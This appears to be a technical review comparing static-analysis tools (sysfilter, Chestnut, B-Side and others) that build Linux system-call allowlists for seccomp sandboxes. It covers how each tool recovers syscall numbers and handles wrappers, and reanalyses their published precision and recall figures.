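Every program runs some code before main, which sets a minimum length for its allowlist. In ordinary programs, the start-up code that loads shared libraries can always reach calls such as mmap, which reserves memory, and mprotect, which changes memory permissions. sysfilter permits 40 system calls even for /bin/false, a command that only reports failure. Of the roughly 30,000 Debian programs that DeMarinis and colleagues analysed, only mtcp_restart had fewer than 40. It had 17, because it is statically linked and makes system calls directly instead of through library functions.

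A filter that takes effect after start-up can leave out many of these calls. For the command `true`, which only reports success, Chestnut's compiler version lists 3 calls and its binary version lists 32. The compiler version installs the filter just before main and counts only code reachable from main and exit. The binary version has to permit the start-up calls because its filter is already active when the program starts. As a result, the compiler version blocked mprotect in all 396 busybox utilities, while the binary version blocked it in none of the programs tested.

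Start-up code may not explain the whole gap between 3 and 32, because the libraries also differed. Canella and colleagues tested the compiler version on programs statically linked with musl, and the binary version on dynamically linked programs built with GCC on Ubuntu.

A list built only from the code reachable from main and exit would omit the system calls of a function like f9, which runs before main and which main never calls. This omission is risky if such start-up functions run after the filter takes effect.

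TAILOR, a tool from *The devil is in the detail* (Xing, Cao and colleagues, 2022), finds most system calls by analysing the C library's source code, but it runs programs to record the calls that set up their environment, such as those that load files into memory. Xing, Cao and colleagues found that these start-up calls stayed much the same from one library function to another, so a trace should capture them more reliably than the rest of a program's calls.

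### Analysing each library once

Many programs share the same libraries, so most tools save their results. B-Side does the slowest part of the analysis once per library and stores the results in a file called a shared interface. The file lists which functions call which, the system calls each function can make, the function addresses each one takes, and any calls to other libraries. In tests by Thévenon and colleagues, 326 dynamically linked programs depended on 59 libraries whose own code made system calls.

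B-Side finds which library functions a program can reach and follows their calls into other libraries. It then resolves each library's calls through function pointers again, using only the function addresses that the reachable code takes. The same saved file for a library can therefore give a shorter list of system calls for one program than for another.

Chestnut's binary version saves less detail. For each function a library exports, it stores the system calls the function can lead to, then combines the entries for the functions the program uses. Canella and colleagues accepted the extra calls this adds to the allowlist because building a single graph of a program and all its libraries would have taken hours or even days. It took about 45 seconds to process the C library once.

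Xing and colleagues built a similar table for glibc and found that most of its functions lead to fewer than 20 system calls. The 50 terminal commands they tested called an average of 76 library functions each. Reachability shortens the list so much partly because a typical command uses only a small part of the library.

A library function can make different system calls in different versions, as glibc's open() does, so anyone who uses saved analysis results has to regenerate them after each library update.

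Callbacks also complicate library-by-library analysis. A program can pass one of its own functions to a library's sorting routine, which then calls it through a pointer. Because the call is in the library but its target is in the program, a tool that examines each file separately could miss the connection. sysfilter avoids this by putting the program and all its libraries in one graph and keeping address-taken functions from every file.

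### Plugins loaded at run time

Some programs load more libraries while they run, usually by calling dlopen with a file name and then dlsym with the name of a function. The program's file needn't list these libraries. sysfilter identified about 37% of dlopen arguments and 89% of dlsym arguments in the Debian programs by analyzing their code. The other names might come from a configuration file or from the user, in which case analyzing the code alone can't identify them.

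glibc looks up user accounts and host names through plugins, and a system configuration file determines which ones it loads. sysfilter handles this as a special case by reading the same file and adding the matching libraries to its analysis. The resulting allowlist is right for that configuration, but an administrator who later switches to another lookup service may need a new allowlist.

For other plugins, sysfilter and B-Side both rely on the user to name the files. Thévenon and colleagues consider this acceptable because fewer than 10% of the 557 programs they examined use dlopen. But they chose programs whose own code contains a syscall instruction, so the share among ordinary programs could differ. Chestnut's binary version assumes that a program loads no plugins, and Canella and colleagues use tracing for programs that do.

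A program can still load a plugin that nobody named for the analysis, because sysfilter analyzes the loader and permits the calls it needs. The program may fail later, when the plugin makes a call that isn't on the allowlist. Naming every installed plugin would prevent this, but the allowlist would then include calls from plugins that the program never loads.

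## Working out which call is made, and the problem of wrappers

Once a tool knows which code can run, it can list the places where the program enters the kernel. On x86-64 Linux these are `syscall` instructions, which are easy to find if the disassembly is correct. The system call number is in `%rax`, so the tool must also work out every value that `%rax` could hold at each of these instructions.

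DeMarinis and colleagues ignore 32-bit calls made with int 0x80, which their filter's architecture check blocks anyway.

### Where the constant comes from

In most programs the system call number is a constant in the code. Thévenon and colleagues distinguish three cases by how the constant reaches %rax. They describe these cases in terms of basic blocks, which are sequences of instructions that execution enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom. The examples below use system call numbers 0 (read) and 2 (open).

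| Where the program sets the number | Example |
|---|---|
| In the same block as the `syscall` | `mov $2,%eax`, then `syscall` |
| In an earlier block | One branch runs `mov $0,%eax`, another runs `mov $2,%eax`, and both continue to a shared `syscall` |
| In an earlier block, by way of memory | The program writes 2 to the stack, later loads it from there into %rax, then runs `syscall` |

When the constant is in the same block, a tool only has to read back a few instructions. According to Thévenon and colleagues, angr's built-in method and Confine, an earlier tool for containers, search only that block and the ones directly before it.

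When the constant is set in an earlier block, the tool needs the control-flow graph, which shows which blocks can run after which. It has to follow every path backwards, because different paths can set different system call numbers. In the table's second example, the tool should report both read and open.

The system call number is even harder to determine when it is stored in memory, because the instruction that loads %rax specifies only a location on the stack, and the tool has to work out what the program last wrote there.

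### How far back each tool looks

sysfilter uses a standard compiler technique called use-define chains. A `syscall` instruction uses %rax, and the chain links it to every instruction that could have set the value it reads. sysfilter collects the constants from those instructions, so it would find both numbers in the example with two branches. If one of the instructions reads from memory, sysfilter doesn't try to work out the value.

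Sysfilter also never looks outside the function that contains the `syscall` instruction. DeMarinis and colleagues chose this limit because C libraries normally load the system call number just before making the call. Among about 30,000 Debian programs, they found only two that departed from this pattern in a way sysfilter couldn't handle.

Chestnut's binary version steps backwards from the `syscall` one instruction at a time. If the program copied %rax from another register, Chestnut starts tracking that register instead. Canella and colleagues give an example with these six instructions:

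| Instruction, last to first | What Chestnut knows about %rax |
|---|---|
| `syscall` | Unknown |
| `mov $0xd,%edx` | Unknown |
| `lea 0xf(%rip),%rsi` | Unknown |
| `mov %ebx,%eax` | Same as %rbx |
| `xor %edi,%edi` | Same as %rbx |
| `mov $0x1,%bl` | 1, which is write |

The instruction sets only the lowest byte of %rbx, so the last step gives the correct answer only if the program had already cleared the higher bits.

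Chestnut stops searching after a number of instructions that the user can set. Canella and colleagues used 30 and considered that enough, but Thévenon and colleagues argue that it is too few for many programs and libraries. They also looked at Chestnut's code and report that it follows only `mov` and `xor` instructions between registers, so it can't follow a constant through memory. It needs `xor` because compilers usually set a register to zero by XORing it with itself, and zero is the system call number for `read`.

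Chestnut also has a problem when execution can reach the same `syscall` instruction from several places, because the system call number may differ depending on the path. Canella and colleagues acknowledge that handling this would need more complex symbolic execution. They left it out because compilers usually put a separate `syscall` wherever the program needs one. In the example with two branches, a search that steps backwards could stop at the constant in the nearer branch and miss the one in the other.

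B-Side does use symbolic execution, which runs code with unknown values kept as symbols. When the simulated program writes a constant to the stack and loads it again later, the constant is still there, so memory is no longer an obstacle. The difficulty is the number of paths. Each branch that depends on an unknown value can double it, and 30 such branches in a row give up to 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. B-Side therefore can't execute a whole program this way from its entry point, and starts near the `syscall` instead:

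1. It takes the blocks that lead directly to the `syscall`, then the blocks that lead to those, and so on.
2. From each block, it symbolically executes the code forward to the `syscall` and reads %rax.
3. If %rax holds a definite number, B-Side records it and looks no further back along that path.
4. If %rax is still a symbol, B-Side moves further back and tries again.

In an example from Thévenon and colleagues, the three blocks closest to the `syscall` leave %rax unknown. Two earlier blocks load 0 and 2 into it, so B-Side lists read and open, and it doesn't examine the code before those blocks.

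B-Side uses the backward search only to choose starting points, then executes forwards from them, steering each run toward blocks already known to lead to the `syscall`. This avoids a problem with functions called from many places, such as memcpy, which copies memory. Suppose a function keeps its call number in %rbx, calls memcpy, and then moves the number to %rax for the `syscall`. A purely backward search enters memcpy at its end and leaves at its beginning, which leads to every place in the program that calls memcpy, nearly all of them irrelevant. A forward run that enters memcpy from the right function returns to that function.

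The amount of symbolic execution needed varies a lot between programs. Nginx has about 83,000 basic blocks, but B-Side had to execute only 21 symbolically to recover its system call numbers, which took 9 seconds. For memcached, it executed 1,105 blocks and took 810 seconds, more than twice as long as angr took to build the control-flow graph.

### Functions that take the number as an argument

All these methods have trouble with system call wrappers, which receive the call number as an argument. The best known is the C library's syscall() function. A programmer who writes `syscall(SYS_futex, ...)` makes the futex call, which threads use to wait for each other. According to Chromium's system call documentation, C headers define the SYS_ constants for use with this function. DeMarinis and colleagues found that libraries tend to make calls such as futex directly because the C library has no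 separate function for them.

In this example the caller puts futex's number, 202, in %rdi, the register for a function's first argument. The wrapper copies %rdi to %rax, moves the other arguments into the registers from which the kernel reads them, and executes `syscall`. The constant is therefore set in a different function from the one that executes `syscall`.

A tool that examines only the wrapper finds no constant. A tool that searches back through the wrapper's callers finds the constants of every caller, including those the program never uses. This search may also never finish, because a widely used wrapper causes the same path explosion as memcpy.

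Wrappers are common outside glibc too. Thévenon and colleagues list examples in Go and Rust, in the debugging tool Valgrind, and in programs that monitor others through ptrace. They say Go's wrappers take their arguments on the stack, so the system call number passes through memory as well as between functions. The C library musl has a second wrapper, __syscall_cp(). Canella and colleagues explain that it adds a cancellation point, where a thread can stop if another thread has asked it to.

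sysfilter treats glibc's syscall() as a special case. It finds the reachable functions that call syscall() directly and uses its normal method to track %rdi inside each one. This gives the right constants as long as each caller sets the number itself. If reachable code stores the address of syscall(), the program could call it through a pointer with any number, so sysfilter stops.

Thévenon and colleagues write that sysfilter doesn't support wrappers, without mentioning this special case. Their criticism does apply to wrappers with other names, because sysfilter has no general way to recognise a wrapper. It also wouldn't give a program's own version of syscall() the same special treatment.

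Chestnut's compiler version also relies on names. It checks whether each call in the source code is a `syscall` in inline assembly or a call to syscall() or __syscall_cp(). If so, it takes the first argument as the call number. This covers musl, the C library that Canella and colleagues used with it. But a wrapper written for one project would pass its own argument along, so the compiler would find a variable where it needs a constant.

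Thévenon and colleagues report that Chestnut's binary version has a built-in detector for glibc's wrapper, and they confirmed that it couldn't identify the calls of Go programs or of musl. Canella and colleagues present Chestnut's support for programs that aren't position-independent as an advantage over sysfilter, and name a Git server written in Go as an example of software that earlier tools couldn't process. That support is of little use if Chestnut can't recover the program's call numbers. Chestnut also failed on 227 of 231 statically linked programs in B-Side's evaluation, and Thévenon and colleagues traced the failures to wrappers.

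### B-Side's test for a wrapper

B-Side finds wrappers without using a list of names. For each function that contains a `syscall`, it checks whether the function always determines the system call number itself, somewhere between its first instruction and the `syscall`. If the number can come from outside the function, B-Side classifies the function as a wrapper. The test has two phases, and B-Side runs the slow one only when necessary.

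The quick phase looks only at registers:

1. Starting from the `syscall`, B-Side searches backwards for `mov` instructions that determine %rax, and stops at the beginning of the function.
2. If the value came from another register, B-Side traces that register in the same way.
3. If the value came from memory, B-Side counts it as undetermined.
4. If B-Side can determine the value, the function is not a wrapper and the test ends.

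The other phase confirms or rejects the functions that remain:

1. B-Side symbolically executes the function from its first instruction to the `syscall`, treating the arguments as unknown.
2. If %rax then holds a definite number, the function is not a wrapper.
3. If %rax is still a symbol, the function is a wrapper, and B-Side records which argument supplied the number. The argument may be in a register or on the stack, depending on the programming language.

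A function might write the constant 2 to the stack, load it into %rax and make a system call. The register check can't follow the constant through memory, so it flags the function as a possible wrapper. Symbolic execution finds that %rax is always 2, so the function is not a wrapper. In glibc's syscall(), the register check traces %rax to %rdi and finds nothing in the function that sets %rdi. Symbolic execution confirms that %rax depends on the first argument.

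Once B-Side has found a wrapper, it executes toward the wrapper's first instruction and reads the argument that holds the system call number, rather than executing toward the `syscall` and reading %rax. For glibc's syscall(), that argument is in %rdi on entry. Each caller then has its own set of numbers, and B-Side can leave out callers that the program never reaches.

Finding the wrappers took from 33 seconds for SQLite to 213 seconds for the load balancer HAProxy, across the six applications that Thévenon and colleagues used for validation.

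### A wrapper with 40 callers

An invented example shows how much this step matters. Suppose a library has one wrapper, which 40 of its functions call, each with a different system call number. A program that uses the library can reach only two of these functions, one that calls futex and one that calls getrandom, which supplies random bytes. The program also makes ten other system calls without the wrapper, and every tool finds those. None of the ten is among the 40 made through the wrapper, so the program can actually make 12 different system calls.

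The table shows the resulting allowlists, using the total of 347 calls for Linux 5.5.

| How the tool handles the wrapper | Calls on the list | Needed calls missing | Calls the program never makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises it and checks only the reachable callers | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Misses it and collects every caller's constant | 50 | 0 | 38 |
| Can't resolve the number and omits the call | 10 | 2 | 0 |
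| Can't resolve the number and aborts | No list | – | – |
| Can't resolve the number and allows everything | 347 | 0 | 335 |

If the tool misses the wrapper, the list still won't break the program, but it includes 38 calls, out of 50, that the program doesn't need and only other functions in the library use. If one of those functions mounts file systems, the list permits mount. The list also stops being specific to the program, because any other program that reaches even one of the 40 functions gets the same 40 calls.

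Omitting the call gives the shortest list but breaks the program. As in the log-counting example, F1 is higher for this list (0.91) than for the list with 50 calls (0.39).

To produce a list of 12, the tool must recognise the wrapper and also know which callers the program can reach. If a function pointer causes the call graph to include five more callers that the program can't reach, the list grows to 17.

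A second layer of wrapping causes more trouble. Suppose the 40 functions call a helper, which passes the number on to the wrapper. sysfilter's method for syscall() looks for the constant only in the function that calls the wrapper. That function is now the helper, which doesn't contain the constant. B-Side can search further back, but its wrapper test applies only to functions that contain a `syscall`, and the helper has none. B-Side might therefore treat the helper as ordinary code and collect all 40 constants again.

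### What the tools do when they can't find the number

DeMarinis and colleagues designed sysfilter to abort by default when the system call number comes from memory or when code stores the address of syscall(), because the allowlist might otherwise be incomplete. A user can ask for a warning instead, and sysfilter then continues with the numbers it has found and omits the rest.

B-Side keeps searching further back, and if the search never finishes, it stops at the three-hour limit without producing a list. In the tests by Thévenon and colleagues, 15% of timeouts happened while B-Side was recovering call numbers, usually after it had explored thousands of blocks, and another 12% happened during the wrapper test. They don't describe a separate rule for when B-Side runs out of code to explore without finding the number.

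Chestnut's binary version appears to omit the call and rely on tracing to add it later. Canella and colleagues report that tracing added 13 calls for SQLite, four each for Nginx and memcached, and three for Redis. They attribute the gaps to edge cases in their prototype that a full implementation could handle. Some gaps may have come from calls through pointers that angr failed to resolve, so the figures don't show how often the system call number was the problem.

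Omission can't fully explain Chestnut's behaviour, though, because dropping every system call number it couldn't resolve would tend to produce short lists. When Thévenon and colleagues ran Chestnut, it listed around 270 calls for most programs, with little difference between them. They blame its poor precision partly on wrappers, and one would expect such long, similar lists if Chestnut were collecting the constants of a whole library.

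None of these tools has a documented setting that allows every system call when the analysis can't determine a call's number. Only this response would produce a usable list that is certain to include every call the program can make, but the list would no longer restrict anything.

The best response depends on who wrote the code. For trusted software, omission is the worst, because the program may not fail until it reaches a rarely used function. Aborting at least shows that the list is incomplete, so someone can test the program further or add the missing calls by hand.

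In an agent's sandbox there may be nobody to do that. If the analysis aborts and the sandbox runs the program anyway, the program gets every call that the sandbox's general filter permits, which would be about 300 calls under ai-jail's filter.

The ranking changes for hostile code. A program could include a single `syscall` whose number comes from a file or the network, which no static analysis could resolve. If the tool then allowed every call, the program's author could use this to switch off the derived filter. If the tool omitted the call, hiding the number would achieve nothing, because the filter would refuse any call that wasn't already on the list. Refusing to run the program would also be safe. This follows from how filters work, but these studies didn't test it. Like sysfilter's developers, Canella and colleagues assume that the program isn't malicious.

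### Programs that choose the number at run time

Some legitimate programs also have no fixed set of system call numbers to find. The two Debian programs for which sysfilter couldn't construct a list were Qemu and stress-ng. Qemu is an emulator, and one of its modes runs Linux programs built for other processors by translating their system calls into calls to the host's kernel. The calls it makes in this mode depend on the program it is running. stress-ng tests a computer by putting it under heavy load, and deliberately exercises a wide range of kernel features.

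DeMarinis and colleagues report that both contain code that can make arbitrary system calls, which they say is expected given what the programs do. A better analysis wouldn't help much, because when the system call number comes from the program's input, a list that is complete for every input must contain every number the input could select. For Qemu, a useful allowlist would have to come from the program it emulates. For a language interpreter that lets scripts pass any number to syscall(), it would have to come from the script.

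Two programs out of about 30,000 is a very small share, but the sample consists of C and C++ programs packaged by Debian. The wrappers that Thévenon and colleagues describe in Go programs are a more common obstacle, and with these wrappers the system call number is usually a constant somewhere in the code.

### Why B-Side's list can still be incomplete

Thévenon and colleagues don't promise a complete list, partly because the control-flow graph that B-Side gets from angr may be missing paths. B-Side searches backward from each `syscall` until every path has led to a constant. They say this guarantees the correct system call numbers for every path, but the guarantee covers only the paths in the graph. If angr has missed a jump into the code just before the `syscall`, B-Side won't find the number set on that path.

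The other reason is that wrapper detection is a heuristic. They checked it against several versions of the C libraries glibc, musl and Bionic (Android's), and of Go and Rust. These cover most of the wrappers an ordinary Linux program is likely to contain, but a programmer can always write a new one.

A good test of B-Side would be a function that takes the system call number sometimes from a constant and sometimes from its argument. Suppose the function calls `read` unless its caller supplies another number. The allowlist should then include `read` and every number the callers supply. If B-Side overlooked the argument, it would list only `read`. If it classified the function as a wrapper and looked only at the argument, it could miss `read`. The published description doesn't explain how B-Side handles such a function.

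Both sysfilter and Chestnut missed some calls on the six applications for which B-Side missed none. Thévenon and colleagues believe this is mainly because of wrappers.

For sysfilter, this is hard to reconcile with its own evaluation, in which Nginx, Redis and SQLite all passed their tests with its filters in place. DeMarinis and colleagues had left out tests that start arbitrary external programs, such as the Perl scripts in Nginx's test suite, and those tests could account for some of the missing calls. The two evaluations may also have used different versions of the programs. Or sysfilter may have been set to warn instead of abort in B-Side's evaluation, which would have made it produce incomplete lists where it would normally produce none.

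## How many unneeded calls the tools allow

In the most direct comparison of the three tools, B-Side produced the shortest lists, but about a third of the calls it listed never appeared when the programs ran. Thévenon and colleagues measured accuracy on six applications. They then ran the tools on 557 other programs and counted the calls on each list, but did not check which calls the programs used.

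### Six applications under their test suites

The six applications were Redis, Nginx, HAProxy, memcached, the database SQLite and the web server Lighttpd. The researchers ran each application's full test suite under strace and treated the recorded calls as the correct answer. A call on a tool's list but not in the trace counted as a false positive, and a call in the trace but not on the list counted as a false negative.

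| Application | B-Side F1 | sysfilter F1 | Chestnut F1 | B-Side precision if recall is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Nginx | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 67% |
| HAProxy | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 77% |
| memcached | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 79% |
| Lighttpd | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 68% |
| SQLite | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 64% |

Thévenon and colleagues report no false negatives for B-Side, so its precision, shown in the last column, is F1 / (2 − F1). They give its average F1 as 0.81, although the six scores average 0.82. An F1 of 0.81 corresponds to a precision of 0.81 / 1.19, or about 68%, so roughly one permitted call in three never appeared in the trace. The program did not need these calls, at least in the parts that the test suite ran.

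Some of the published counts are inconsistent. Thévenon and colleagues write that B-Side listed between 49 and 84 calls for these applications, or between 58 and 92 "when accounting for false negatives", but with perfect recall there should be no false negatives. Elsewhere they give 93 calls for Nginx. They explain neither inconsistency, so the claim of perfect recall deserves a little caution.

The simple formula assumes that a tool missed no needed calls, so it doesn't work for sysfilter and Chestnut, which both missed some. With a recall of R, precision is F1 × R / (2R − F1). sysfilter's average F1 of 0.53 would mean a precision of 36% if it had missed nothing, 40% if its recall were 0.8, and 56% if its recall were 0.5. The simple formula gives the lowest precision that fits the score, and a tool that omits many needed calls can be more precise than that.

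Chestnut's low scores come mainly from its long lists, which allowed more than 268 calls for every application. If a program made 60 different calls and a list of 268 included them all, F1 would be only 0.37. A list that long is less likely to omit a needed call, and Chestnut did miss fewer calls than sysfilter.

### 557 Debian programs

For the larger test, Thévenon and colleagues used every program in Debian 10 whose own code contains a `syscall` instruction. The programs were written in C, C++, Haskell, Go and other languages.

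| | B-Side | sysfilter | Chestnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static programs finished, of 231 | 227 | 1 | 4 |
| Dynamic programs finished, of 326 | 214 | 108 | 306 |
| All programs finished, of 557 | 441 | 109 | 310 |
| Average calls listed, static | 32 | 24 | 28 |
| Average calls listed, dynamic | 55 | 96 | 274 |
| Average calls listed, all | 43 | 95 | 271 |

The counts are a better guide than the percentages printed beside them. For dynamically linked programs, the printed success rates are 85.9% for Chestnut and 30.3% for sysfilter, but the rates calculated from the counts are 93.9% and 33.1%.

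The overall averages of 43, 95 and 271 calls overstate B-Side's advantage. More than half of the programs B-Side finished analyzing were statically linked, and these had shorter lists. The other two tools finished almost no static programs. On dynamically linked programs, B-Side listed an average of 55 calls, against 96 for sysfilter and 274 for Chestnut. These averages still cover different sets of programs, because each includes only the programs that tool finished.

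Leaving out programs that a tool failed to analyse probably skews the results towards easy cases. B-Side timed out on 112 dynamically linked programs. Large, complicated programs are more likely to time out, and they may well make more kinds of system call.

Anyone running those 112 programs still has to give them some filter. If every dynamically linked program without a derived list ran under a general filter that permits 300 calls, about as many as ai-jail's, the average program would have 139 permitted calls with B-Side, 232 with sysfilter and 276 with Chestnut. B-Side would still permit far fewer calls than the other two, but its average would be two and a half times the published 55.

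DeMarinis and colleagues had far fewer failures when they ran sysfilter on Debian's development distribution, where it produced allowlists for 30,398 of 33,829 programs, or about 90%. The median list had 90 system calls, nine in ten lists had no more than about 145, and the longest had 215 of the kernel's 347.

The two samples differ in ways that could affect the success rate. The survey covered C and C++ programs, most of which make system calls only through libraries, while the B-Side test selected programs that contain their own `syscall` instructions. The list lengths are still similar, with a median of 90 calls in the survey and an average of 96 for dynamically linked programs in the B-Side test.

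A filter that allows 90 calls blocks about three quarters of the system call interface. DeMarinis and colleagues surveyed the length of the lists but didn't measure how many of the 90 calls were unnecessary.

### How many permitted calls the programs used

Canella and colleagues compared the system calls Chestnut permitted with the calls 18 programs used. To find the calls used, they ran a program's test suite if it had one and otherwise ran the program with different options. Chestnut's binary version permitted 61 calls on average, and its compiler version permitted 47. Ten of the 18 programs were small busybox utilities, which lowers both averages.

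Over all 18 programs, the tests used 497 of the 1,099 calls that the binary version permitted, or 45%. For the compiler version the total was 415 of 849, or 49%. The share varied widely between programs:

| Program | Binary version: used / permitted | Compiler version: used / permitted |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 72 / 102 | 72 / 92 |
| memcached | 59 / 102 | 54 / 88 |
| Nginx | 51 / 106 | 48 / 105 |
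| Redis | 42 / 93 | 35 / 85 |
| FFmpeg | 27 / 91 | 27 / 63 |
| mutool, for PDF files | 15 / 69 | 16 / 61 |
| true | 12 / 32 | 1 / 3 |

The binary version's figures include calls made during start-up, while the compiler version's begin at main.

Some of these ratios may be too high. Canella and colleagues don't make clear whether SQLite's 72 used calls include the 13 that the binary version missed and tracing added. If they do, SQLite used only 59 of the 102 calls that static analysis listed, or 58% instead of 71%.

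Zhan and colleagues found a much larger surplus with sysverify. They tested 80 common utilities and 20 programs from popular container images. The tool permitted an average of 87 of 335 calls per program, and never more than 99. The researchers then ran each program 100 times with different inputs and recorded an average of 14 calls, about 16% of those permitted.

These figures don't mean that sysverify is four times less precise than B-Side, because they were measured against different kinds of runs. A test suite tries to exercise everything a program can do, so its trace approximates the calls the program needs. The calls recorded in ordinary runs are closer to what particular tasks need. The 16% therefore partly reflects features that sysverify correctly found in the programs but that nobody used in those runs.

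On average, 39 of the 87 permitted system calls depended on a call through a function pointer, and none of the programs made any of those 39 in the tests. Removing them would still leave 48, more than three times the 14 observed. So in this sample, better analysis of function pointers could remove at most about half of the surplus. The programs can apparently reach the other 34 unobserved system calls through direct function calls alone, perhaps when handling an error or when a user chooses an unusual option.

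### The disagreement over Chestnut

Canella and colleagues report that Chestnut's binary version lists 106 calls for Nginx, 93 for Redis, and 102 each for memcached and SQLite. Thévenon and colleagues got more than 268 for each of the four.

The difference is large enough to change whether Chestnut ranks above or below sysfilter. The counts from Canella and colleagues imply that Chestnut's average F1 for these four applications is between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on whether the used calls include those that tracing added. In the B-Side comparison, Chestnut averages 0.32 on the same four applications and sysfilter about 0.54.

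Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology add some independent evidence. In *Exploring automated system call sandbox policy generation*, Selyem (2024) ran several tools on SQLite, Redis and the GNU version of ls, which lists files. The thesis reports the number of calls blocked out of 373, the total on a newer kernel. The table shows the number permitted, which is 373 minus the number blocked.

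| Tool and version | Who ran it | Redis | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnut, binary | Canella and colleagues | 93 | 102 |
| Chestnut, binary | Thévenon and colleagues | Over 268 | Over 268 |
| Chestnut, binary, on dynamic programs | Selyem | 274 | 274 |
| Chestnut, binary, on static programs | Selyem | 81 | 75 |
| Chestnut, compiler | Canella and colleagues | 85 | 92 |
| Chestnut, compiler | Selyem | 87 | 77 |
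| sysfilter | DeMarinis and colleagues | 103 | – |
| sysfilter | Thévenon and colleagues | Over 103 | Over 103 |
| sysfilter | Selyem | 98 | 104 |

Selyem also tested Confine, the earlier tool for containers, which permitted between 172 and 185 calls for the three programs.

Different versions of Redis or the kernel probably don't explain the disagreement, because the sysfilter results for Redis are similar wherever the table gives an exact count. The Linux distribution doesn't explain it either, because Canella and colleagues tested the binary version on Ubuntu 18.04 and Selyem still got 274 calls for Redis on the same release.

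The problem seems limited to dynamically linked programs. For a static build of Redis, Selyem got 81 calls, close to the 74 that Canella and colleagues report for theirs. The compiler version's results for Redis are also close, at 87 and 85.

One possible cause is that the researchers ran different parts of Chestnut. The binary version includes two analysis scripts, syscalls.py and cfg.py. Selyem got the long lists from syscalls.py, while cfg.py produced no list for any of the dynamically linked programs. Thévenon and colleagues cite syscalls.py when they discuss how Chestnut works. The method Canella and colleagues describe relies on angr's control-flow graph, which cfg.py tries to build. Neither group says which script produced its list sizes, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

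Another possible cause is a bug in a later patch. Khartskhaev (2024), in *System Call Sandboxing*, had to modify the binary version to make it run, and it then listed 266 calls for ls. Khartskhaev suspected that the modification had introduced a bug, because the original figure was 39. However, that figure was for busybox's small version of ls, and Khartskhaev tested the GNU version. A list of 266 is still far too long for GNU ls, for which sysfilter permitted 80 calls in the other thesis.

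Selyem used Khartskhaev's patch, so the two theses aren't independent evidence. Thévenon and colleagues don't mention a patch but got lists of about the same length. The patch is therefore less likely to explain the length, though it still could.

The previous section raised the possibility that Chestnut collects every constant in a library. Khartskhaev's results suggest that it doesn't always do this. The modified code listed only 154 calls for a C program that prints one line, even though that program also uses the C library. If Chestnut always collected every constant in the library, this list should have been nearly as long as the one for ls.

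The cause is still unknown. Other researchers got the average of 271 calls by running the released code, so it is weak evidence of how precise Chestnut's published method could be. But nobody has reproduced the much shorter lists for dynamically linked programs in these later tests.

### Test runs as a yardstick

Canella and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't establish with certainty which calls a program needs, because this would require time-consuming formal proofs. They relied on tests and measured how much of three applications' code the tests ran:

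| Application | Lines run | Functions run |
|---|---|---|
| memcached | 77% | 91.9% |
| Redis | 77% | 61.5% |
| FFmpeg | 59.3% | 61.7% |

More than a third of the functions in Redis and FFmpeg never ran, so any system call that only those functions make would count as a false positive. SQLite's developers maintain tests that cover every branch in its code, but even those tests can't reproduce every state of the machine it runs on.

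An incomplete trace can also hide false negatives. Suppose a program can make 60 calls, and its test suite triggers 50 of them. A tool lists 75 calls, including all 50 from the trace but only 7 of the other 10. The tool has missed 3 calls, but comparing its list with the trace would show no false negatives.

| | Measured against the trace | Measured against the program |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50/75 = 67% | 57/75 = 76% |
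| Recall | 50/50 = 100% | 57/60 = 95% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The trace makes the list look less precise than it is. It also makes the list look complete, although with the filter in place the program would break whenever it tried to make one of the three missing calls. B-Side also got an F1 of 0.80 with no observed false negatives for Redis and Nginx, so those scores can't rule out a few missing calls.

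The choice of tests can affect measured precision as much as the choice of tool. For SQLite, Selyem recorded 32 calls with a set of hand-picked inputs, while Canella and colleagues recorded 72 with the test suite. sysfilter's list of 104 calls would have a precision of at most 31% against the first trace and 69% against the second. The researchers used different builds of SQLite, but a gap this large makes it risky to compare precision figures from different studies.

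Recording a program many times can still miss some of its system calls. Zhan and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each program, then tested the programs again and looked for calls missing from the recordings. Small programs such as ls made no new calls, but the database server MySQL made up to seven. The researchers accept that some of the calls they never observed may be rare but legitimate.

Traces can also contain calls that the program itself doesn't make. strace starts its record with the execve call that launches the program, so Khartskhaev's script discards the first line. Chestnut's tracer automatically follows child processes, so their calls appear in the parent's record. This is useful for building a filter that the child will inherit, but it makes the trace harder to compare with a list derived from the parent's code alone.

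Researchers can also test a derived filter by installing it and checking whether the program still works. DeMarinis and colleagues did this with their test suites, and Canella and colleagues ran a public Nginx server for six months under a filter from Chestnut's compiler version. The server handled about 100,000 requests without attempting a blocked call. These tests can reveal missing calls but not unneeded ones, because a filter that permitted every call would pass them all. The Nginx test also exercised only some of Nginx's features, because the server hosted a single website.

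Khartskhaev combined the two approaches on a small scale. The thesis compares Chestnut and Callander, another static analysis tool, with traces of four programs, and also runs the programs under the resulting filters. These are the results for ls and for Openbox, a window manager:

| Program and source of the list | Calls permitted | Permitted but not in the trace | In the trace but not permitted | Did the program work? |
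|---|---|---|---|---|
| ls, trace | 39 | – | – | Yes |
| ls, Callander | 77 | 46 | 8 | Yes |
| ls, modified Chestnut | 266 | 234 | 7 | Listed files but not their properties |
| Openbox, trace | 59 | – | – | Couldn't launch applications |
| Openbox, Callander | 149 | 94 | 4 | Started, but errors prevented normal use |
| Openbox, modified Chestnut | 287 | 233 | 5 | Failed to start |

Callander's list lacked eight calls from the trace, but ls still worked. Khartskhaev ran Callander on Ubuntu and recorded the trace on Arch Linux, which may explain some of the mismatch because different C libraries can make different calls for the same job.

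Chestnut's filter permitted 266 calls and still broke ls, while a filter that permitted 39 worked. A long list therefore doesn't guarantee that a program will run. The filter built from the Openbox trace stopped Openbox from launching applications, although Openbox had launched them while Khartskhaev was recording the trace. Firejail, the sandbox that applied the filter, may have been the cause, so a failure like this doesn't necessarily mean that the filter lacks a needed call.

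## What the excess calls permit

The length of an allowlist is a poor guide to what a program can do under it. For the media tool FFmpeg, Chestnut's compiler version permits 63 calls and its binary version permits 91, but only the shorter list lets FFmpeg start other programs. Across the 18 programs that Canella and colleagues tested, the compiler version's lists were shorter on average, but only 9 of them excluded both of the calls that start a program, execve and execveat. The binary version's lists excluded both calls for 14 programs.

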